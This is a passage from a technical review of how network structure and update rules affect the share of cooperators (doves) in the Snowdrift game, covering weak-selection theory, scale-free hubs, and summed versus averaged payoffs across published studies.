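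Under death-birth updating, the rivals are two neighbours of the player that died. On a network without triangles, each has played the dead player but not the other rival. Among each rival's surviving neighbours, one is certain to share its strategy, and the strategies of the other k − 2 are random draws. A hawk's ability to exploit doves therefore counts only through its game with the dead player, which may have been a hawk too. Averaging over the cases where the dead player was a hawk or a dove reduces the weight on T − S from 1 to 1/(k + 1).

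In the same example, with 40% doves, a dove competing for an empty place earns 2.95 on average and a competing hawk earns 2.00. Doves keep spreading until they make up 78% of the population, at which point doves and hawks both earn 3.52.

Imitation updating combines both kinds of competition. A player's neighbours compete with each other, as in death-birth updating, but also with the player itself, which has played against all of them. The results therefore lie between those of birth-death and death-birth updating.

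Ohtsuki and Nowak also examined pairwise comparison, in which a random player picks a random neighbour and copies its strategy with probability 1/(1 + exp(−w × payoff difference)). This gives exactly the same correction as birth-death updating, because under both rules the two competitors are neighbours who have played each other.

### Majorities and takeovers

For birth-death updating, the formula can be rearranged as

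x − 1/2 = (1/2 − r) × k/(k − 2).

The network increases the share of whichever strategy would have the majority under random mixing, so doves gain if r is below 0.5 and lose if it is above. Compared with random mixing, the distance between the share of doves and one half doubles with four neighbours and grows by a third with eight. With k neighbours, doves take over completely when r is below 1/k and die out when it is above 1 − 1/k. For four neighbours, these thresholds are 0.25 and 0.75.

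Death-birth updating favours doves at every r, because the term favouring hawks in the correction, 2r/(k + 1), is always smaller than the term favouring doves, which is 1. As r approaches 1, doves almost disappear from a well-mixed population, but about 30% remain on a network where each individual has four neighbours. Imitation also favours doves at every r, but only about 7% would remain on the same network.

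Cassese (2018), in *Replicator equation on networks with degree regular communities*, gives the conditions for a complete takeover by doves in terms of the injury cost C and the prize G:

- birth-death: C/G > k
- imitation: C/G > k(k + 1)/(k + 3)
- death-birth: C/G > k(k − 1)/(k + 1).

With four neighbours, an all-dove population becomes evolutionarily stable once the cost of injury exceeds 4 times the value of the prize under birth-death updating, about 2.9 times under imitation and 2.4 times under death-birth. Stability here is defined as in *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*, which adapts the term to graphs. Under random mixing, an all-dove population is never evolutionarily stable.

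Cassese nevertheless concludes that imitation promotes cooperation more than death-birth does. His own thresholds contradict this, since the threshold for imitation is higher than the one for death-birth at every k. He bases his conclusion on simplified conditions that guarantee a takeover on networks with unequal degrees. These conditions lie further above the true thresholds for imitation than for the other rules, but that shows only that they are less precise for imitation.

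The order of birth and death matters mostly when players have few neighbours. With eight neighbours and r = 0.6, doves make up 37% of the population under birth-death, 51% under imitation and 54% under death-birth. The correction is at most 1/(k − 2) in either direction, where k is the number of neighbours. On a regular network with about 47 neighbours per player, the average in the New Orleans Facebook network, it would shift the share of doves by at most about two percentage points.

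The update rule also affects average payoffs, because local reproduction puts hawks next to hawks. At k = 4 and r = 0.6, players earn an average of 0.44 per game under birth-death updating, 0.80 under imitation and 0.89 under death-birth, compared with 0.64 in a well-mixed population. A well-mixed population with 30% doves, the same share as under birth-death, would earn 0.51, so clustering accounts for part of the loss under birth-death.

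### Structure coefficients and mixed rules

Another way to compare rules is the structure coefficient, σ. It summarizes the effect of a network and an update rule in one number, which does not depend on the payoffs. Under weak selection, cooperators are favoured over defectors if

σR + S > T + σP.

*The conflict between self-interaction and updating passivity in the evolution of cooperation* (Wang, Zhu and Szolnoki, 2023) applied this condition to the common form of the Snowdrift game, where it becomes σ + 1 − r > 1 + r. Doves are therefore favoured when r is below σ/2.

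A finite population without mutation eventually becomes all hawks or all doves. Doves are "favoured" if they take over more than half the time when half the players start as doves. For large regular networks, σ is 1 under birth-death updating, (k + 3)/(k + 1) under imitation and (k + 1)/(k − 1) under death-birth. With four neighbours (k = 4), doves are favoured below r = 0.5, 0.7 and 0.83 respectively. The replicator equation gives 50% doves at these same values, so the two methods agree.

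Smaller populations are less favourable to doves. For death-birth updating on a regular network of N players,

σ = (k + 1 − 4k/N) / (k − 1).

On a square grid where each player has four neighbours, this lowers the limit on r to 0.73 for 25 players, but it is already 0.83 for 400. Wang and colleagues simulated grids of 25, 400 and 10,000 players, and the results agreed well with their predictions. They acknowledge that their formula for the expected final share of doves, which goes beyond the condition on σ, is not rigorous for this game.

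Their model also connects the update rules. A player's own strategy gets a weight v in the competition for its place, and its neighbours share the rest equally. *Evolution of cooperation under a generalized death-birth process* (2023) describes ordinary death-birth updating as the case of zero weight. In a large population,

σ = [(k + 1) + (k − 1)v] / [(k − 1) + (k + 1)v].

If v = 1/(k + 1), the player counts as much as each neighbour, and σ takes the value for imitation. As v approaches 1 and players rarely change, σ falls to 1, the birth-death value. This reluctance to change applies equally to both strategies, but it hurts doves because it makes players compete more with the neighbours they have just played.

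Wang and colleagues compared this with self-interaction, in which a player also plays against its own strategy. This could represent an animal that interacts with its own offspring. Self-interaction helps doves because two doves earn 1 each when they meet, while two hawks earn 0. When a player's own strategy had the same weight in the game as in updating, the benefit to doves was the larger effect. When its weight in updating was three times its weight in the game, raising both weights first hurt doves and then helped them.

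*Mixed updating in structured populations* (Brewster, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies populations in which each step is death-birth with probability δ and birth-death otherwise. Its own results do not cover games, but it reports an earlier theorem by Zukewich and colleagues for a Prisoner's Dilemma in which a cooperator gives up c to give its opponent b. On a regular network, where each individual has k neighbours, evolution favours cooperation if b/c > k/δ. The ratio therefore needs to exceed only k when every step is death-birth, but the threshold rises as birth-death steps become more common. When every step is birth-death, no ratio is high enough.

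Since σ does not depend on the payoffs, this theorem also gives a result for Snowdrift. It implies σ = (k + δ)/(k − δ), so doves are favoured if

r < (k + δ) / (2(k − δ)).

At k = 4 and r = 0.6, doves are favoured when more than about 36% of steps are death-birth, so they can benefit from the death-birth rule even if the population follows it only some of the time.

### Networks with unequal degrees

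When players differ in degree (their number of neighbours), the order of birth and death matters even without a game. Brewster and colleagues cite results for populations where all players have equal fitness. Under death-birth updating, the chance that a player's strategy eventually takes over is proportional to the player's degree, since a player with many neighbours competes for many empty places. Under birth-death updating, the chance is inversely proportional to degree, since the offspring of any neighbour may replace the player. Brewster and colleagues proved that the two effects cancel exactly when the two kinds of step are equally likely.

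Ohtsuki and Nowak suspected, but could not prove, that their equation would also work on many networks with unequal degrees if k stood for the average degree. In the Prisoner's Dilemma simulations of *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs* (Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues, 2006), the conditions for regular networks, b/c > k for death-birth and b/c > k + 2 for imitation, had roughly held on random graphs and scale-free networks.

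Cassese extended the equation to networks of regular communities, where everyone within a community has the same degree, degrees differ between communities, and only a few links connect the communities. He calculates a correction for each community and averages the corrections, weighted by population share. By this calculation, unequal degrees help doves under death-birth updating. If half the players have 3 neighbours and half have 9, doves reach 81% at r = 0.6, compared with 61% on a regular network of degree 6.

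This result depends on a questionable averaging step. Communities evolve at different speeds, and by Ohtsuki and Nowak's formulas the community of degree 9 changes about ten times as fast as the one of degree 3. Cassese averages the speeds and the corrections separately, then multiplies the two averages. Averaging the products instead gives the community of degree 9 much more influence and lowers the share of doves to 58%, slightly below the share in the regular network. Both methods also assume that all communities have the same share of doves, which is doubtful when few links connect them. Cassese's equation is therefore weak evidence that unequal degrees help doves.

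*Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) avoids these approximations. It mainly studies games whose payoffs change over time, but its formulas also cover a fixed Snowdrift game under death-birth updating on any connected network, with averaged payoffs and weak selection. The method traces each player's strategy back to the neighbour it was inherited from, then to that neighbour's neighbour, and so on. This line of ancestry is a random walk on the network, and the sooner two players' walks meet, the more likely the players are to share a strategy.

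Let τₙ be the average time until two walkers meet if they start at opposite ends of a random walk of n steps. In terms of the structure coefficient, the condition of Zhang and colleagues for doves to be favoured over hawks is r < σ/2 with

σ = (τ₂ + τ₃ − τ₁) / (τ₁ + τ₂ − τ₃).

On a regular network, this reduces to the earlier formula for death-birth updating. On other networks, a computer can find the meeting times by solving a set of linear equations.

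One example is a scale-free network in which each new player makes three links, so the average degree is about 6. Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma there requires b/c above about 9.9, which corresponds to σ ≈ 1.22. In Snowdrift, doves are therefore favoured over hawks below r ≈ 0.61, compared with 0.70 for a large regular network of degree 6. The size of the network may explain part of the difference, but the example provides no evidence that hubs help doves when players average their payoffs.

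Zhang and colleagues also warn that, in Snowdrift, σ does not determine whether a single dove is more likely to take over than it would be by chance alone. On the same scale-free network, a single dove is more likely than chance to take over if b/c is above about 1.15 (r below 0.77). When r is between 0.61 and 0.77, a single dove therefore does better than chance even though evolution favours hawks over doves. Two studies could reach opposite conclusions about cooperation in this range only because they define success differently.

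### What weak selection leaves out

*Evolution of cooperation under a generalized death-birth process* raises the objection that weak selection "almost neglects the driving force of evolution", and answers that many things besides the game affect fitness. This defence is reasonable for a contest that is a small part of an animal's life, but less convincing for fights in which an injury may be fatal.

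Assuming weak selection also removes much of what happens on lattices under strong selection. Doves and hawks arrange themselves as they would if payoffs made no difference, so r has no effect on the shape of a patch, and the branching threads of doves do not appear. Because pair approximation ignores clustering, the theory gives the same result for an eight-neighbour grid and a random network of degree 8. In small populations, chance may change the share of doves more than a tiny difference in payoff does, so a prediction of 78% requires a population large enough for weak selection to outweigh chance.

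Results for weak selection need not hold under stronger selection. Zhang and colleagues cite work showing that, in games with more than two players, the ranking of strategies can change with the strength of selection. They also cite evidence that no efficient method can calculate the outcome on every network for every strength of selection. Researchers therefore study strong selection mainly through simulations and on a few highly symmetrical networks.

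This limits how far the theory can explain Hauert and Doebeli's finding that a lattice often harms doves. Ohtsuki and Nowak treat one of the rules in that study as equivalent to pairwise comparison, and say its results agree qualitatively with their own birth-death result, since both studies find fewer doves at high r. They find a quantitative comparison difficult because Hauert and Doebeli did not study weak selection.

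Hauert and Doebeli mainly used the replicator rule, under which a player never copies a poorer neighbour, however small the payoff difference. Shrinking all payoff differences therefore only slows the process down. Under pairwise comparison with weak selection, by contrast, a player copies a poorer neighbour almost as readily as a richer one. This difference probably helps explain why the fraction of doves on the eight-neighbour lattice fell below 1 − r from about r = 0.1, whereas the birth-death formula predicts a loss only above r = 0.5.

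## Hubs and summed payoffs

Zhang and colleagues found no sign that hubs help doves in their scale-free example, but they assumed averaged payoffs and weak selection. The best-known evidence that hubs do help comes from *Scale-Free Networks Provide a Unifying Framework for the Emergence of Cooperation* (Santos and Pacheco, 2005), which used strong selection and summed each player's payoffs from all their games. Summing gives well-connected players a large advantage whatever their strategy, but doves benefited from it far more than hawks.

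### The 2005 simulations

Santos and Pacheco placed 10,000 players on preferential-attachment networks with an average degree of 4, in which each newcomer makes two links. By the standard formula for such networks, half the players have only two neighbours, while about 37 have 40 or more. The largest hub usually has around 200.

In each generation, all players update by a version of the replicator rule. If player x has picked a neighbour y with a higher total, it copies y's strategy with probability

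(P_y − P_x) / (D × k),

where P is a player's total, D is the usual divisor (1 + r in the common form) and k is the larger of the two players' degrees. On a regular network the degrees cancel, which leaves the replicator rule with averaged payoffs. The rule therefore does something new only where degrees differ.

For Snowdrift, Santos and Pacheco fixed the cost of shovelling at 1 and varied the benefit. Since Snowdrift payoffs need no added constant, the common form describes their model exactly even though players sum their payoffs.

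They ran 100 simulations for each value of r. On scale-free networks, cooperation dominated over the whole range, and the share of doves fell below 80% only at high r. On regular rings, the share stayed near 1 − r or below it. At r = 0.5, random mixing leaves 50% doves, while the scale-free networks had more than 80%. Masuda, in *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation*, used 5,000 players with an average degree of 8 and also found more doves on scale-free networks than on random regular networks, where the share was close to 1 − r.

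### How a hub changes its own neighbourhood

At r = 0.6, a dove earns 1 from another dove and 0.4 from a hawk, while a hawk earns 1.6 from a dove and nothing from another hawk. A hub with 40 neighbours, 20 of them doves, therefore earns 32 if it is a hawk and 28 if it is a dove. A neighbour with only two links can earn at most 3.2, so it is likely to copy the hub in either case. A hawk hub's payoff falls as its dove neighbours become hawks, whereas a dove hub's payoff rises as its hawk neighbours become doves.

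| Neighbours that share the hub's strategy | Hawk hub earns | Dove hub earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 40 | 64 | 16 |
| 20 of 40 | 32 | 28 |
| 22 of 40 | 28.8 | 29.2 |
| 36 of 40 | 6.4 | 37.6 |
| 40 of 40 | 0 | 40 |

A hawk hub's success lowers its own payoff, because the neighbours that copy it become hawks and it can no longer exploit them. A dove hub earns more with every follower. If the two hubs have equally many followers, the dove hub earns more once followers make up more than 2r/(1 + 2r) of each hub's neighbourhood. This threshold is 55% at r = 0.6 and only 67% at r = 1, so the hawk hub loses its lead after a fairly modest amount of copying at any r.

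Under the copying rule, hubs also change strategy much more slowly than their followers, which gives the followers time to change the ranking. A player with two neighbours picks the hub half the time and copies it with a probability of 40% to 50%, so it tends to follow within four or five generations. Suppose the dove hub with 28 points has a link to the hawk hub with 32. The dove hub picks the hawk hub once in 40 generations on average and copies it with probability 4/64, so the switch would take about 640 generations.

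Once 36 of each hub's 40 neighbours share its strategy, the hawk hub earns 6.4 in total and the dove hub earns 37.6. The dove hub can no longer copy the hawk hub, which now earns less, but the hawk hub has a 1.2% chance per generation of copying the dove hub, so it takes about 80 generations on average to switch. After switching, it still has 36 hawk neighbours, but it earns 0.4 from each of them and 1 from each of its four dove neighbours, for a total of 18.4. This is far more than a hawk with two links can earn, so its neighbours begin to copy it again, this time becoming doves.

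Szabó and Fáth (2007), in *Evolutionary games on graphs*, explain the mechanism with the same arrangement of two linked hubs, each surrounded by many players with few links. They add that random influences from the rest of the network must not be too strong.

The advantage of dove hubs depends heavily on S, the 0.4 that a dove earns from a hawk. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in *Evolutionary game theory*, point out that S must be positive for a cooperator to gain from having more neighbours regardless of their strategies. In Snowdrift, a dove hub surrounded entirely by hawks still earns 16, and the hawks will probably copy it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, S is zero or negative, so the same hub would have a zero or negative payoff.

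Because of this difference, Snowdrift should be much less sensitive to the starting mixture than the Prisoner's Dilemma. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm (2024), in *Other ways of computing payoffs and other decision rules*, reproduced Santos and Pacheco's rule for a Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 1.1875 and S = −0.1875. Starting with 50% cooperators, nearly the whole population came to cooperate. Starting with 20%, cooperation ended very low, and with 10%, most runs ended with no cooperators. A cooperating hub with 40 defecting neighbours would earn −7.5 in this game, so it needs cooperators around it from the beginning. In Snowdrift, a dove hub can recruit its first followers from among hawks.

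Direct observations of hubs come mainly from the Prisoner's Dilemma, but they are consistent with the mechanism. Masuda found that players with few neighbours changed strategy more often than hubs, which settled early on cooperation. In *Dynamical Organization of Cooperation in Complex Topologies*, Gómez-Gardeñes, Campillo and colleagues looked at players that never stopped cooperating. These players formed several clusters on random networks with similar degrees, but on scale-free networks they always formed a single cluster, which contained the hubs.

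The mechanism works only when payoffs are summed. Averaging them removes a hub's advantage from playing more games, and subtracting a large enough amount for each game turns that advantage into a disadvantage. The mechanism also depends on players copying one another. *Memory-Based Snowdrift Game on Networks* has players use their memory of past games instead, and reports high cooperation even though defectors occupy the hubs.

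### Links between hubs

In a preferential-attachment network, the oldest players have the most neighbours, and they also tend to have links to each other because they joined when the network was small. Santos and Pacheco therefore had to find out whether doves benefit from the hubs themselves or from the connections between them. They used three controls:

- They kept every player's degree but made the links random. This removes the tendency of old hubs to be neighbours and isolates the effect of unequal degrees.
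- They let the network grow by uniform attachment, so that newcomers chose their neighbours without regard to degree. Older players still collect more links, but very large hubs do not develop. In a network of 10,000, the best-connected player would have about 25 neighbours instead of about 200. This separates the effect of growth from that of preferential attachment.
- They removed the links between hubs. The hubs keep their other neighbours but can no longer copy each other directly, which isolates the effect of contact between them.

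Santos and Pacheco report that cooperation fell whenever they weakened or removed the correlations between players. The third control tests contact between hubs most directly, because random links leave much of that contact in place. In networks with these degrees, a player with 40 neighbours would by chance have two or three neighbours with at least 40 of their own.

If the direct links between hubs are cut, the hawk hub in the earlier example, which earns 6.4, can learn only from ordinary neighbours. A dove next to the hub needs at least eight neighbours to earn more than 6.4, even if all of them except the hub are doves. If exactly one of the hub's neighbours is such a dove and earns 7.4, the hub will copy it after about 2,500 generations on average, compared with about 80 for a linked dove hub. Cutting the links would thus make hawk hubs convert about thirty times more slowly, but they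 could still convert.

Nath, Sinha and Roy (2021), in *Scale-free networks may not necessarily witness cooperation*, found that more links between hubs do not always mean more cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. They built preferential-attachment networks of 1,024 players and repeatedly swapped the ends of pairs of links, which made hubs more or less likely to be neighbours without changing any player's degree. To measure how much the hubs were linked to each other, they multiplied the degrees at the two ends of each link, added up the products and divided by the highest sum possible with the same degrees. The players summed their payoffs and used Santos and Pacheco's copying rule.

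Cooperation was highest when this index was between about 0.35 and 0.45. It was lower when hubs were linked mostly to low-degree neighbours or mostly to each other. At high values of the index, most hubs defected.

Nath and colleagues conclude that hubs, and links between them, may not be responsible for cooperation. Their results are evidence against the idea that linking hubs together always helps. They are weaker evidence against the role of hubs themselves, because the ratio of cooperating to defecting hubs peaked at an index of 0.4, where overall cooperation was also highest. A plausible explanation is that a hub needs many neighbours with few links, who reward or punish its strategy by copying it, and a few neighbouring hubs from which it can copy a better one. Nath and colleagues set S to zero, so cooperating hubs earned nothing from defectors. In Snowdrift, the best amount of contact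 between hubs could be different.

### From equal to very unequal degrees

The 2005 study compared regular rings with scale-free networks. Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts (2006), in *Evolutionary dynamics of social dilemmas in structured heterogeneous populations*, also tested networks between these two extremes and varied the game. They fixed R at 1 and P at 0 and varied T from 0 to 2 and S from −1 to 1, which covered Snowdrift, the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt. In the Stag Hunt, each player does best by matching its opponent's choice, and mutual cooperation gives the highest payoff.

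Snowdrift occupies the part of this plane where T is above 1 and S is between 0 and 1. With random mixing, the share of doves there is S/(S + T − 1). The common single-parameter form of the game follows the line T + S = 2. Santos and colleagues require T + S to be below 2, so this line is on the edge of their Snowdrift region. For the same T, the other games in the region have a smaller share of doves. At T = 1.6, for instance, the share is 40% on the line, where S is 0.4, but 25% if S is 0.2.

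They used four kinds of network with 10,000 players, all but the first with an average degree of 4. Each simulation began with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors, ran for 10,000 generations and then averaged the results over 1,000 more. In Snowdrift, the results were as follows:

| Network | Differences in degree | Result in Snowdrift |
|---|---|---|
| Complete graph, everyone linked to everyone | None | Same coexistence as under random mixing |
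| Random network with a Gaussian tail of degrees | Mild | More doves; hawks in the majority only when T is large |
| Scale-free network with random links | Extreme | Doves dominate at every T |
| Scale-free network from preferential attachment | Extreme | Hawks disappear |

The second row matters because many real networks are not scale-free. Even mild differences in degree noticeably raised the share of doves, so the benefit does not depend on a few very large hubs. Santos and colleagues also tested networks whose power law breaks off at high degrees and found intermediate levels of cooperation.

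The last two networks have identical degrees, so the difference between them must come from who is linked to whom. In Snowdrift this difference is fairly small, because doves already dominate when the links are random. Unequal degrees account for most of the gain in cooperation, and links between old hubs account for the rest.

Santos and colleagues write that hawks died out across the entire Snowdrift region on preferential-attachment networks. This seems too strong for the corner near T = 2 and S = 0, which corresponds to r close to 1, because the 2005 simulations used the same kind of network and the same rule and had fewer than 80% doves there.

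They also explain why the other two games gain less. Many long-range links make it hard for cooperators to form compact clusters, which hurts them when S is negative. Unequal degrees more than offset this loss. Doves in Snowdrift do not depend on compact clusters, so they get the benefit of unequal degrees with little of the loss.

The results held for populations from about 100 to 100,000 players, though chance made them less clear in the smallest. They also held under asynchronous updating, and when Santos and colleagues replaced the copying probability with other functions that increase with the payoff difference. But all these functions are zero when the neighbour has a lower payoff, so none of the checks allowed players to copy a less successful neighbour by mistake.

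Izquierdo and colleagues did allow for mistakes in their Prisoner's Dilemma. When players had a 1% chance of choosing a strategy at random instead of following the rule, cooperation fell from nearly 100% to about 50%. Mistakes by hubs could also reduce cooperation in Snowdrift. At r = 0.6, a dove hub with 40 dove neighbours earns 40, and if it switches to hawk by accident, it immediately earns 64. Its neighbours then copy the mistake before the hub's payoff collapses. The hub would recover more easily than in the Prisoner's Dilemma, for the reasons given above, but a population with regular mistakes would probably have fewer doves than in the 2005 and 2006 simulations.

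### Does the gain survive other copying rules?

On lattices, replacing the replicator rule with best-takes-over could turn a loss for doves into a gain. Roca and colleagues tested whether the effect of hubs is as sensitive to the update rule. They compared random regular networks, ordinary random graphs (whose degrees vary moderately) and preferential-attachment networks, all with an average degree of 8.

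The players summed their payoffs. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2008) explain in *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation* that each player plays once with every neighbour, so its total payoff is its degree multiplied by its average payoff per game. Their version of the replicator rule divides the payoff difference by the larger of the two players' degrees, as Santos and Pacheco's does. The comparison therefore tests whether the gain depends on the update rule, but not whether it depends on how players count their payoffs.

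Under the replicator rule, the share of doves in Snowdrift rose clearly from the regular networks to the random graphs and again to the scale-free networks. The effect on the Stag Hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma was weaker. Under best-takes-over, the share of doves in Snowdrift also rose, but cooperation in the Stag Hunt fell as degrees became more unequal. Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma was highest on the random graphs, where degrees differ moderately. Roca and colleagues describe the gain in Snowdrift as quite robust to changes in the average degree and the update rule.

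This fits how hubs work, because best-takes-over speeds up both halves of the process. A neighbour of a rich hub copies it at once, and a hawk hub that has lost its victims immediately copies its richest neighbour, without having to pick it by chance. On a lattice, no player has a lasting advantage in the number of games, so the outcome depends on the shape of the border between doves and hawks, which small changes in the rule can alter.

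Roca and colleagues see the effect as a bias in how players alternate between strategies. On a regular network, each player in Snowdrift keeps switching between dove and hawk. When degrees are unequal, well-connected players tend to stop switching and stay doves, and they then draw the rest of the population partly or completely towards cooperation.

The network's effect on cooperation nearly disappears when players choose their best reply instead of copying others, or when selection is weak enough. Roca and colleagues used the pairwise comparison rule on scale-free networks and lowered the strength of selection, which they write as β instead of w, from 10 to 0.01. At β = 10, the results resembled those of the replicator rule. As β fell, the network had less influence.

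Summed payoffs help explain why the effect fades. Suppose a hub earns 30 points more than the neighbour it has picked. At β = 1, it practically never copies that neighbour. At β = 0.1 it does so about 5% of the time, and at β = 0.01 about 43% of the time. A dove hub then often copies a hawk with two links before its own strategy has had time to spread. A single value of β can also be misleading on an unequal network. At β = 0.1, selection is strong between a hub and its followers, but between two players whose totals differ by one point it is so weak that copying is close to a coin toss.

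Zhang and colleagues' example differs from these results without contradicting them, because their model removed both the payoff advantage of hubs and the strong selection that lets hubs keep a successful strategy.

### Removing hubs

If hubs drive cooperation, removing them should reduce it. Perc (2009), in *Evolution of cooperation on scale-free networks subject to error and attack*, tested this on preferential-attachment networks of 5,000 players with an average degree of 4. In separate simulations, he either deleted players at random, which he called error, or repeatedly deleted the player who currently had the most neighbours, which he called attack. He averaged 200 runs for each setting.

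Perc kept Santos and Pacheco's payoffs but updated players one at a time and reversed the direction of copying. A randomly chosen player tries to pass its strategy to a random neighbour, and can succeed only if it has the higher payoff. A hub with 40 neighbours can therefore pass its strategy to only one of them per turn, whereas under the original rule many neighbours can copy it in the same generation.

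Random deletion made practically no difference, even when Perc removed 6% of the players. Most of the deleted players had few links, so removing them hardly changed the inequality of degrees, which he measured as the variance of the degrees divided by their average. This inequality fell steeply when he instead deleted the players with the most links.

The effect of deleting hubs on cooperation in Snowdrift depended on r. Below r = 0.36, deleting up to 3% of the players, all of them hubs, barely reduced cooperation. Between about 0.36 and 0.65, the share of cooperators rose slightly at first. The loss of cooperators became severe only as r approached 1. Perc reports that 87% of cooperators were lost in the Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 2 and S = P = 0. After rescaling, this is the same game as Snowdrift at r = 1, so the loss there should be about as large.

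The lack of harm at low and moderate r does not show that hubs are unimportant, because deleting the top 3% removes roughly those players who had 14 or more neighbours, and the remaining players still differ in degree. Santos and colleagues found that mild differences are enough to help doves unless T is large. As r approaches 1, a dove hub also earns less from hawks, and at r = 1 it earns nothing from them. It then needs many dove followers to stay ahead, and a moderately connected player cannot gather enough. This would explain why the largest hubs matter most at high r.

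Perc attributes the decline at high r to the loss of inequality, but the attack also breaks the network apart. He calculates that such a network splits into isolated pieces once an attacker has removed about 2.8% of the players (140 of 5,000). The decline in cooperation levels off close to this point. In a small isolated piece, doves cannot return once the last one has gone, because players can only copy strategies that a neighbour already uses. In the smallest piece, a dove and a hawk linked only to each other, the hawk always earns more and the dove eventually copies it. The experiment therefore cannot show how much of the loss at high r comes from missing hubs rather than fragmentation. A control that evened out the degrees to the same extent but kept the network in one piece would separate the two effects.

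Perc suggests that his results show why societies protect kings and presidents, and that the practice might have evolutionary roots. The simulations offer little support for this because the remaining players cannot form new links after a deletion, whereas real followers who lose a leader usually find another.

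## Summing payoffs, averaging them and charging for each game

In Santos and Pacheco's model, hubs spread their strategies because they play many games and add up the payoffs. If players average their payoffs instead, or have an amount deducted for each game, hubs lose some or all of this advantage. In some models, scale-free networks then have fewer doves than lattices do.

### When totals and averages rank players differently

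On a regular network, where every player has k neighbours, each player's total payoff is k times its average payoff, so both measures rank the players in the same order. On such a network, the choice between them makes no difference under the replicator rule.

Summing payoffs instead of averaging them does have an effect under the Fermi rule, another name for the pairwise comparison rule that Ohtsuki and Nowak studied. A player copies a random neighbour with probability 1/(1 + exp(−β × payoff difference)), where the payoff difference is the neighbour's payoff minus the player's and β is the strength of selection. If β is 1 and a neighbour on a four-neighbour lattice earns 0.5 more per game than the player, the player copies that neighbour 62% of the time when payoffs are averaged and 88% of the time when they are summed. Maciejewski, Fu and Hauert (2013), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in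 Populations with Heterogenous Structures*, point out that summing on a regular network, where every player has k neighbours, is like averaging with selection k times as strong. Under weak selection, this changes only the speed of evolution.

When players have different numbers of neighbours, averaging payoffs instead of summing them can change which player scores higher. At r = 0.6, a dove hub with 36 dove and 4 hawk neighbours totals 37.6. If one of those hawks has four neighbours, all doves, it totals 6.4, so with summed payoffs the hub never copies it under the replicator rule. But the hawk averages 1.6 per game and the hub 0.94, so with averaged payoffs the hub copies the hawk 41% of the times it picks that hawk for comparison. If all four hawks average 1.6, the hub becomes a hawk after about 24 generations on average.

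A dove's average cannot exceed 1, however many doves surround it, while a hawk averages more than 1 at r = 0.6 if over 62.5% of its neighbours are doves. In a random half-and-half mixture, a quarter of the hawks with two neighbours pass this threshold because both neighbours are doves, but only about 4% of the hawks with 40 neighbours pass it. The players most worth copying therefore usually have few neighbours.

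Ichinose and Sayama (2014), in *Invasion of cooperation in scale-free networks*, tracked how strategies spread in the Prisoner's Dilemma. They started with 5,000 defectors and let cooperators appear by mutation. With averaged payoffs, strategies spread only from players with fewer neighbours to players with more. With summed payoffs, players with widely varying numbers of neighbours passed on their strategies, though not to hubs.

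Ichinose and Sayama found much more cooperation when payoffs were summed than when they were averaged. The gap narrowed as they raised the average degree from 4 to 16, because cooperation fell with summed payoffs and rose with averaged ones. They attribute the rise to rare cooperators being more likely to be linked to each other when everyone has more neighbours. Such links should matter less in Snowdrift, where a lone dove can often survive among hawks.

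### From totals to averages

In *Social Dilemmas and Cooperation in Complex Networks*, Tomassini, Luthi and Pestelacci repeated the 2005 Snowdrift simulations on scale-free networks of 10,000 players. They reproduced the high share of doves when they summed payoffs, but the share fell to about the level found on regular and random graphs when they averaged them.

They also tested how settled populations respond to disturbances. With summed payoffs at r = 0.5, they switched the strategy of one to five hubs that had been playing the majority strategy, and about a third of the populations did not return to their earlier state within 6,000 time steps. With averaged payoffs, disturbances had no noticeable effect. Summing payoffs therefore makes the population more cooperative but also more dependent on a few hubs.

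To study cases between total and average payoffs, they divided each player's total by k^d, where k is the player's number of neighbours, so that d = 0 gives the total and d = 1 gives the average. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation fell steadily as d rose. Szolnoki, Perc and Danku (2007), in *Towards effective payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma game on scale-free networks*, also found a continuous decline, down to the level of regular graphs. Yet strategies generally kept spreading from players with more neighbours to players with fewer, and the direction reversed sharply only when payoffs were fully averaged. Cooperators still occupied the hubs even where overall cooperation was moderate.

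The earlier example helps explain why the reversal comes so late. At d = 0.5, the dove hub with 37.6 points scores 5.9, while the hawk with four dove neighbours scores 3.2. The hawk overtakes the hub only when d exceeds about 0.77.

### Lattices against scale-free networks

Maciejewski and colleagues compared the two ways of counting payoffs across a wide range of games, with R fixed at 1 and P at 0. They placed 2,500 players either on a 50 by 50 lattice with four neighbours each or on preferential-attachment networks with the same average degree. Players followed the Fermi rule and started as an equal mixture of the two strategies. Each run lasted 16 million updates, or 6,400 per player, and the researchers averaged the results of 500 runs.

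With summed payoffs, the scale-free networks had more cooperators than the lattice in Snowdrift, the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt. With averaged payoffs, this advantage was much weaker, and the scale-free networks had fewer cooperators than the lattice when T was below 1 + S. In the common form of Snowdrift, where T is 1 + r and S is 1 − r, this condition holds when r is below 0.5.

A well-mixed population would also be half doves at that border. In Ohtsuki and Nowak's theory, a regular network increases the majority strategy's share under this copying rule. Plausibly, then, a scale-free network with averaged payoffs increases that share less than a lattice does. It would then have fewer doves than the lattice when doves are in the majority and more when hawks are.

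A star network, in which one hub is linked to many players who have no other neighbours, shows the effect of averaging clearly. The outer players play only the hub, so their average payoffs depend heavily on its strategy, whereas the hub's average hardly changes when one outer player switches. In Maciejewski and colleagues' analysis of very large stars under weak selection, evolution favours cooperators if T − S is below 2 with summed payoffs, but only if it is below 1/2 with averaged payoffs. Since T − S is 2r in Snowdrift, evolution favours cooperators at every r below 1 with summed payoffs, but only below r = 0.25 with averaged payoffs. In a large well-mixed population, the limit is r = 0.5.

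### How often players interact

These simulations assume that everyone plays every neighbour before anyone updates. A hub with 200 neighbours would have to play 200 games first, so Maciejewski and colleagues also tried a model in which playing takes time. At each step, a random player plays one game with a random neighbour with probability ω. Otherwise, it compares its total payoff with a random neighbour's. Both players in a game add their payoffs to their totals, and a player's total resets to zero when it copies someone. On average, a player starts nine games per comparison at ω = 0.9 and one game per nine comparisons at ω = 0.1.

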